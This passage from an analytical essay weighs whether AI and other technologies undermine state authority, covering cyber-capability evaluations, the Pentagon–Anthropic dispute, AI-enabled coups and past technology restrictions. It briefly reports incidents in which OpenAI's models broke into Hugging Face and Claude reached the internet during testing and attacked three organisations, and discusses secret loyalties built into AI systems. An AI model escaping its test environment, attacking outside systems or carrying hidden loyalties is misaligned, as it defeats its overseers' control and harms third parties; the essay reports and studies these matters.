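- A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no login credentials.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

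The small network made the model's task harder by offering fewer ways in, but easier by leaving less to search. The test is good evidence that careful design alone will not stop such a model once it has a foothold, but it doesn't show whether the model could avoid being noticed.

How much that matters depends on how good the defenders are. Suppose an attack takes k steps, and that at each step the defenders have an independent chance r of catching and stopping the intruder. The chance of getting all the way through is then:

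(1 − r)^k

With 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and a 5% chance of detection at each, a model that never failed on an unwatched network would finish undetected about 19% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, it would do so about 3% of the time. Moderately alert defenders could therefore stop most attempts. But if an attempt costs $168 and 3% of attempts work, an attacker who spreads them over many similar organisations would pay about $5,000 per success. Repeated attacks on one target would succeed less often, because the first failure would alert its staff. These detection rates are only illustrations, and a model built for stealth would lower them.

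Tests on real software and hardware also show limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges graded hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite".

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. It gives that rating to models that can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI believes its results support the rating.

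A criminal cannot simply buy the model AISI tested, because the public version has its safeguards on, but could use an open-weight model instead. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests, and by February 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that these results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps frontier models have made since.

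*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in these attacks since September. The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and it said that the attacks were easy to detect and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. So far, then, AI has mostly given more people the powers of an ordinary competent hacker, which are some way short of a state's.

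### Whether defenders gain as much

The best reply to Suleyman is that defenders get the same tools, often earlier. AI companies give some of them early access to new models, and a software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. This increase in repairs began before the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported later that month.

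Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, nevertheless thinks that AI helps attackers more for now, for reasons set out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An intruder either gets in or does not, and automated systems work well with such a clear measure of success. Defence has no comparable measure. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down a business just as an attack can, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon cites a maxim from Halvar Flake, who works in computer security, that attackers face technical difficulties while defenders face political ones.

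Chismon's argument is about running networks, while Horne's figures are about repairing software, so both can be right. AI lets a software maker find and fix a flaw quickly, but each organisation using the software still has to install the fix, and some will take months. The balance between offence and defence therefore differs from one defender to another. A large technology company may become safer, while a hospital with old equipment and two technicians becomes an easier target. Chismon is also describing the present, and attackers will lose much of their advantage if automated defence becomes reliable enough to act without a person's approval.

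Defenders have a harder time in biology than in software, because they can't send out an update that makes people immune. Regulators approved the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Other defences, such as clean indoor air and good masks, work against many pathogens, but governments have to pay for them before an attack. But biological attackers also face obstacles that hackers do not, including the laboratory work and the checks that some makers of synthetic DNA run on orders.

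### Grave harm and the end of the state

A small group might do terrible harm without ending the state. Japan and the United States both kept their authority after major terrorist attacks. Aum Shinrikyo carried out a chemical attack in Tokyo during the morning rush hour. The Japanese police raided the cult's buildings within days and arrested its leaders within months, and the state executed thirteen members in 2018. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and the United States responded by creating a new government department and widening its surveillance powers.

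Those attacks were far smaller than the ones Suleyman fears. The Black Death is closer in scale. By most estimates it killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, more than twice the 15% death rate that Bostrom uses to define the devastation of civilisation. Yet the kingdoms of England and France survived it. The comparison is imperfect because a medieval kingdom did little for its subjects. A modern state may be more fragile because it depends on electricity, payment systems and specialists whom it cannot quickly replace, but it also has far more means of recovery.

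A single attack, even a terrible one, leaves surviving officials who can recruit and rebuild. Repeated attacks are more dangerous if they come faster than the state can recover. Suppose again that N people have access to a weapon, each has a yearly chance p of using it, and the country needs T years to recover from one attack. The average number of further attacks during a recovery is p × N × T. With a million people, a yearly chance of one in a million and a five-year recovery, the average is five, so damage accumulates. With ten thousand people, it is 0.05, so the country would usually recover before the next attack. By this estimate, a small group is most likely to endanger the state when many other groups can carry out similar attacks.

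A small group that could destroy a government would still be too small to replace it. The movements that took power with Kalashnikovs had enough people to police a territory and collect taxes, but a dozen people with a pathogen or a stolen AI model would not. If they brought a government down, its most likely successors would be its own army, a neighbouring country or a larger armed movement, any of which would probably try to run a state.

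## Whether states lose revenue, consent and authority

Even without being attacked, a state can weaken if it loses revenue, its citizens' willingness to obey, or companies' acceptance of its laws. Suleyman's argument is mainly about protection, but other writers expect AI to cause these losses, and some expect it to make governments stronger than ever.

### Taxes when machines do the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have had a reason to educate citizens and extend their political rights because they need them to pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army. If AI systems took over most work, less of the national income would go to wages and more to the systems' owners. Governments would then rely increasingly on taxes from AI profits and have less to gain from looking after their citizens.

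A shrinking wage bill does not necessarily make a state poorer. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American output has gone to labour for over a century. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. These rates are only an illustration, but they show how revenue could change:

| Economy | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
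| Output 100, workers earn 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| Output 100, workers earn 20% | 6 | 12 | 18 | 33% |
| Output 200, workers earn 20% | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |

The government loses a quarter of its revenue if output stays the same, but its revenue rises by half if automation doubles output. In both cases wages supply only a third of revenue, so the government depends less on its workers. Countries without AI companies of their own are the most likely to run short of money, because they could lose the taxes on wages while the profits go abroad. This is still a forecast, since labour's share of income had not fallen much when Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

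### What oil states suggest

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing its citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that AI will affect governments and companies similarly. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A government with enough income from AI would lose the financial reason to pay for schools or support the unemployed.

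Rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources rather than taxes, mostly survive. Saudi Arabia gets about three-quarters of its revenue from oil, by Drago and Laine's figures, and its government is in no danger of losing its monopoly on force for lack of funds. But citizens of such states can demand less in return for their obedience, so the state may outlast the "grand bargain" that Suleyman wants to save.

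But oil money does not always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare. Norway did better still, but it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

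This is encouraging for established democracies, but Drago and Laine doubt that the parallel protects them for long. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, but AI might do that work too. Drago and Laine also expect governments with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat to their rule, which would remove the fear of revolt that may have helped Omanis.

### Whether a state still needs consent

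Suleyman expects citizens to withdraw their consent from a state that cannot protect them. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a state that no longer needs much consent. Today, even collecting taxes depends on most people paying voluntarily, because no government can coerce everyone all the time. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a mutiny. Automated surveillance and weapons would make protest less effective and refusals to follow orders rarer.

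In the milder of the two scenarios, elections continue, crime falls, administration runs more smoothly, and public services may improve. But politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret the law, and the government can ignore voters with fewer consequences than before. In the more extreme scenario, the state becomes totalitarian and serves only itself.

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. Most of them do no paid work or military service, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Voting rights can therefore protect people whose labour the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The disagreement is over whether elections would still protect people if the state needed hardly anybody's labour. There is no direct historical test because, as Kulveit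 and colleagues write of this dependence on human labour, "we have never seen its absence."

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People would keep some leverage for much of the transition. Workers who lost their jobs early could vote for restrictions on AI, and those still in essential jobs could strike. A slow loss of influence gives people more time to resist than a sudden one, although they might not notice it soon enough.

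### Technology companies as rival sovereigns

A few weeks before *The Coming Wave* came out, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI was also moving authority from governments to companies. They wrote that big technology firms had "effectively become independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they created. Outside China, a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where. The companies also understood the models better than any regulator and improved them faster than legislatures could write rules. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore wanted companies to attend international summits on AI and sign the resulting agreements.

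AI companies only partly fit the definition of a sovereign that Herz took from Leibniz. They can constrain their users by cutting off access, but governments can probably constrain the companies. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves wrote that states should always keep a final veto over policy, which would make little sense if states could not enforce it.

Bremmer's best example comes from the war in Ukraine. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he describes how Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites. Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk had real power over a state at war, but it was a foreign state that depended on his equipment and could not compel him. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that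 AI companies could similarly cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. The claim is therefore most convincing for countries that buy their AI from abroad.

Bremmer had changed his view by 2025. He wrote that governments had used export bans and blacklists to take back much of the control they once left to markets, and that some American technology leaders had gone from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it. He now feared that states and technology companies would fuse. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen or erode the other's power, so they also reject the idea that one side must lose. For example, a company that sells a government better surveillance makes both of them more powerful.

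### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tested how far an AI company could refuse its demands. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

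Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk.

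Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

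The dispute is weak evidence that companies are becoming rival sovereigns. Anthropic could decline the Pentagon's terms, as any supplier can, but it could not stop the government from excluding its products, and it could challenge the exclusion only in the government's own courts. If Anthropic wins, one branch of the state will have overruled another. The state will keep its authority over the company either way, but the outcome will affect how freely officials can use it.

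Part of the Pentagon's case nevertheless resembles Bremmer and Suleyman's. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The supplier of a model that an army relies on may be able to limit or change it, whereas a rifle maker loses that control once it has delivered the rifles. The Pentagon could act on this worry because other companies offered similar models. A government with only one supplier would have been in a much weaker position.

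### The European Union's powers over AI models

The European Commission's case is less advanced. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

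The first test arose from accidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own laboratories. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

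The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that unnamed officials and others familiar with the matter think the companies may still have failed to assess risks properly, but that lawyers dispute that the law reaches that far. Bremmer and Suleyman had predicted that AI would have advanced beyond recognition by the time the Act applied in full. The research exemption fits their prediction, because it rests on the assumption that a model does little harm before release. But this gap in the law does not show that the EU is unable to make companies obey it. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the Commission's questions, and neither can easily give up the European market.

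Even if the Commission succeeds, its authority will not belong to any single nation state. Together, the EU's member states have more influence over American AI companies than most would have alone, but to get it they had to hand the decisions to a common body.

### Evidence that AI strengthens governments

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of protests and other unrest with local police contracts for facial-recognition software. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

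Directly comparing places with and without the software would be misleading, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using local weather, which helped to predict whether a prefecture (the level of government below a province) would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Since police purchases do not change the weather, the researchers could compare how places with more and less AI responded to similar conditions.

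They found an effect in each direction:

- **Unrest led to purchases.** When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a usual measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was between 0.35 and 0.38 when they used only the unrest that the weather predicted.
- **Purchases reduced later unrest.** Each additional standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the cut was about half. Cameras alone had no such effect.

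AI bought by other local agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the police software mattered and not just a well-run local government. But unlike the weather, police purchases of AI were not random, so places with more police AI may have differed in some way the researchers missed. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and two of its four versions are statistically significant only by a loose standard. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

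A smaller finding is that police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This bears on Kulveit and colleagues' argument because a government that replaces patrol officers with software has fewer people who might refuse an order. Two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a software company had produced about 49% more software, and such contracts roughly tripled the likelihood that it would begin exporting. Tools that one government buys for political control may therefore become available to others.

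This is consistent with Suleyman's fear of small groups. Facial recognition works against protesters because they gather in public, but someone can grow a pathogen at home. A state could therefore get better at controlling its citizens and still be bad at protecting them from a few determined attackers. We also can't infer much about consent from a fall in protests, because people who are afraid stay at home too.

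### AI-enabled coups

AI could also help a few people take control of a strong state. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, points out that a coup has always needed many helpers, because soldiers have to follow the plotters and officials have to keep working for them. If AI systems did those jobs, a head of state could make the systems loyal to himself alone. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty before the army adopted them. A small group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than its opponents.

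If a coup needs the cooperation of m people in key posts, and each independently agrees with probability q, the chance that all agree is q^m. When q is 90%, that chance is 12% with twenty posts and 59% with five, so automating fifteen of the twenty posts makes the plot about five times as likely to succeed. These figures are only a guide, because people in real coups watch one another and join whichever side seems to be winning. The conclusion that automation helps the plotters is more reliable, because each automated post removes somebody who could have refused.

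An automated army helps coup plotters only if it obeys them. If developers train its AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and outsiders check that the training worked, it might resist a coup better than a human army would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards of this kind, along with audits for hidden loyalties. The safeguards are weakest against a head of government, who may control both the army's systems and the officials who decide what counts as lawful. Armies still consist mostly of people, so there is some time to agree on these safeguards.

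In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier consider the opposing fears together in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They use a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty lasts only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and hold each other in check. A state that overpowers society is a Despotic Leviathan, and one too weak to govern is an Absent Leviathan. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the economists' examples of China as despotic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo as absent, and Britain as inside the corridor.

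Bullock, Hammond and Krier warn that AGI could end a free society by giving overwhelming powers of surveillance either to the government or to private parties who can ignore it. Which is more likely probably depends on whether the government or private parties adopt the technology faster. A rich government that buys early may become despotic, while a poor one that depends on foreign companies may lose what little authority it has.

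### Restriction and concentrated power

Limiting access may increase the danger from concentrated power, because a government that restricts a technology usually exempts its own army and police. Its advantage grows as fewer others have the technology. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, concludes that making AI available to everyone is the remedy for concentration. But that would put the most dangerous capabilities within reach of the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, and it would do little against a government with far more computing power than its citizens.

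One policy can sometimes address both dangers. Courts, legislatures, opposition parties, newspapers and rival companies can check a government with far fewer than a million holders among them. In the earlier illustration, cutting the number of holders from a million to ten thousand removed nearly all of the risk. A restriction could therefore keep a capability from most people and still leave it with thousands of independent institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend sharing powerful systems among several parties so that no group has them alone.

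Such an arrangement works only if the government cannot choose the holders to suit itself. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could already exclude Claude from its own systems. If officials could also decide which companies and institutions may hold a frontier model, they could punish a refusal much more severely.

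## What past restrictions achieved

Suleyman and Bhaskar think history comes close to showing that useful technologies spread whatever governments do, which would make restricting access to AI or synthetic biology wasted effort. They cite a study that found only 24 general-purpose technologies in human history, all of which spread widely. In their account, nuclear weapons are the only technology that anyone has contained even partially. Their examples of failed restrictions include Queen Elizabeth I's resistance to a knitting machine and an Ottoman ban on the printing press.

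The knitting machine is a weak example of a restricted technology. By the usual account, Elizabeth I refused its inventor, William Lee, a patent in 1589 because she feared for the livelihood of hand knitters. A patent would have given Lee a monopoly, so her refusal left everyone else free to build the machine. The supposed Ottoman ban on printing would be better evidence, but it did not exist.

### Whether the Ottomans banned printing

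The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the surviving sources do not support the common account of an Ottoman ban on printing. In that account, Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in the 1480s, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Istanbul had no Turkish press until the 1720s. Her abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), traces the claim to European scholars who wanted to explain why the Ottomans seemed backward.

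Blair (2023) reports in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* that historians had mentioned four Ottoman bans on printing, but Schwartz could find only two decrees about it, both permissive. In 1588 Murad III told his officials to let European merchants sell printed Arabic books. In 1727 Ahmed III authorised İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to open a press. The oldest mention of a ban that Schwartz found was in a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence.

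The Ottomans restricted some printing. Jewish refugees from Spain printed a law book in Istanbul in 1493, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, and Armenians and Greeks later set up presses. But Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, cites two travellers and a Jewish book collector who reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type, the script of Turkish and Arabic books. Müteferrika's permission to print excluded religious works, and the first printed Qur'an that the government approved appeared only in 1874. Even so, *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts block-printed in Arabic script in the 1690s, which may be the government's own or the work of forgers.

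Weak demand probably mattered at least as much as these rules. In 1593 a press in Rome printed the physician Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* in Arabic. Sabev writes that a French scholar later met an Istanbul bookseller who could not sell his copy, even though he priced it far below handwritten ones. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies. Scribes and students seem to have produced enough manuscripts to meet demand.

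The Ottoman Empire's 1727 permission to print did not lead to a surge in books. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing there to the nineteenth century. Some religious scholars supported the press. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) shows that the religious ruling in favour of Müteferrika's press appointed three judges to check its books, and that senior scholars helped to revive the press after he died.

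The supposed Ottoman ban on printing never existed, so it cannot show that bans fail. The case also counts against Suleyman's law of spread, because the printing press was cheap and useful and restricted at most partially, yet it took more than 350 years after Gutenberg's invention to catch on among Turkish readers. The delay fits his argument from incentives better, since that argument predicts rapid spread only where people want the product.

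### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan eagerly adopted firearms after 1543, then deliberately gave them up for the sword for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their counts of guns from local records. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by peasants rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. After an uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639 because farmers needed them to keep boar and deer off the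 crops.

The rulers did control how people used guns. An ordinance of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in a village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Villages registered their guns with the domain and decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto mentions a man who lost his gun because the village thought him selfish. Lords and peasants also kept to an unwritten agreement not to shoot at each other, even during most uprisings. By Suleyman's definition this was fairly successful containment, but it involved little restriction of access.

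Peace made it much easier for Japan to restrict guns. The country fought no foreign war for over two centuries, so a lord who neglected his guns lost nothing by it. In Sakai, a centre of the trade, the number of gunsmiths fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 by 1715. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords rushed to buy modern weapons. Unlike Japan during its long peace, a government that held back AI today would have rivals from the start.

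Japan eventually disarmed its civilians, but under foreign occupation. According to Enomoto, the authorities had confiscated about 780,000 rifles and hunting rifles and nearly 900,000 swords by March 1946. Allied troops searched homes, and the police spread rumours that the soldiers had special detectors. So a government can take back a widespread technology, at least a bulky one, if it is willing to use an occupying army's methods on its own citizens.

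### Nuclear weapons

The limits on nuclear weapons are the best evidence that a restriction can last. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. As far as anyone knows, no private group has built one.

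Scarce material explains much of this. Plutonium for a bomb comes from reactors, and the alternative is uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of that isotope and weapons typically use about 90%. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium (the feed) into an enriched product and depleted waste. Since no uranium-235 disappears on the way, the amount of feed follows from the three concentrations:

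feed = product × (product % − waste %) / (feed % − waste %)

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that much requires roughly six tonnes of natural uranium, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, and several thousand basic centrifuges running for a year. A government can hide such a plant for a while, but a few people in a garage could not run one.

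Political agreement also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, governments eventually agreed on the more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

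The bargain was possible because most of the benefits of nuclear energy don't require bomb material. Ordinary power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, which is useless for a weapon. But the centrifuges that make this fuel can also enrich uranium to the 90% used in weapons, so IAEA inspectors measure stocks, seal equipment and install cameras. At first they mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that was discovered only after the 1991 war. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules, which let inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in countries that accept the rules.

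The worst breach came through a Dutch supplier to a European enrichment company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for the supplier in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen in several countries sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

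A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear designs showed that export controls could not keep them secret. Libya bought a bomb design but never got a working enrichment plant. Knowledge spread much faster than the ability to use it, and the delay gave other governments time to intervene.

It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to the gap between the number of nuclear states Kennedy feared and the number today. Kennedy was giving a warning, and some of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. American protection made a bomb less attractive to allies such as West Germany and Japan, and American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The restriction worked alongside alliances, threats and lack of interest, and would probably have achieved much less alone.

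Suleyman argues that nuclear weapons have been only partly contained, because thousands of warheads remain deployed, new states keep trying to build them, and there have been many accidents and close calls. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a bomber that crashed in North Carolina in 1961 carrying a live hydrogen bomb. Three of the bomb's safety mechanisms failed, and only one prevented an explosion. They attribute the partial success of containment to the cost and difficulty of building the weapons and to the fear of mutual destruction.

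Most of Suleyman's case for calling nuclear containment partial concerns safety. The crash in North Carolina shows that a state with nuclear weapons can nearly destroy part of its own territory, but it isn't evidence that the weapons spread. His definition of containment covers both problems, so "partial" is a fair description. But the restrictions on who has nuclear weapons have held far better than Kennedy feared, and for longer than most restrictions on AI could be expected to.

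### Encryption

The American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed within about a decade. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work for an eavesdropper who tries every possible key. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign messages.

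A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which was already too few to be secure. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need 2^88 hours, or about 35 billion trillion years, to try every 128-bit key. Foreign customers had good reason to want the longer keys, and they could soon get them from outside the United States. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

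People abroad could also get American encryption despite the export rules. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters then published the program's code as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 2000 the government removed most of the export restrictions.

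The American export controls on encryption failed because there was no physical object to control. Anyone with a copy of the program could make another for free, and customs officers could not see it leave the country. The mathematics was also public. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing sales, so the companies lobbied against the rules alongside civil libertarians. Other governments had little reason to enforce an American restriction that helped American spies.

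The rules did keep weaker encryption in widespread use for some years, but the weakness outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including ones Americans used, into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it set up no body to inspect them. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir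 Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Inspectors for the Biological Weapons Convention would have had a harder job than the IAEA's, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a dangerous culture fits in a small vial. Most states still seem to have kept the treaty, perhaps because their generals saw little use for weapons that are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own troops. Those drawbacks would not deter someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

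### Technologies missing from the record

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Technologies that people abandoned or never built may leave almost no objects or documents, so historians can more easily study the ones that spread. For example, Sabev mentions that people in Egypt printed Arabic texts from woodblocks between the tenth and thirteenth centuries and then apparently stopped. Historians know about this printing partly because some fragments survived in an Egyptian oasis.

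A historical survey can greatly overstate how often technologies spread if historians are less likely to know of those that died out. Suppose that out of 100 technologies, 60 spread and 40 died out, and that historians know of 95% of the first group but only 10% of the second. They would count 57 that spread and 4 that did not, and conclude that 93% of technologies spread, when the true figure is 60%. The list of 24 general-purpose technologies has this problem in an extreme form, since only technologies that spread qualify.

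Some restrictions are little known because they worked. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely, and few people now remember that such weapons were possible. Other restrictions can seem more successful than they were because violations stay hidden. Without the defectors, the Soviet biological weapons programme might have stayed secret much longer, and the treaty banning such weapons would have looked like a success. The known cases are therefore more useful for showing how restrictions work or fail than for estimating how often they do.

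### Five conditions for a lasting restriction

The cases differ in five ways that help to explain their results. A restriction is easier to maintain when:

- the technology needs a scarce physical input, such as enriched uranium
- outsiders can see who is making or using it
- few suppliers can provide it
- civilians have little need for the restricted part
- the most powerful parties agree on the restriction and keep to it

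In the table, "yes" means that the condition favoured restriction. The scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Scarce input | Visible | Few suppliers | Little civilian demand | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman printing in Arabic type | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Slow spread, largely from weak demand |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Many guns, little violent use |
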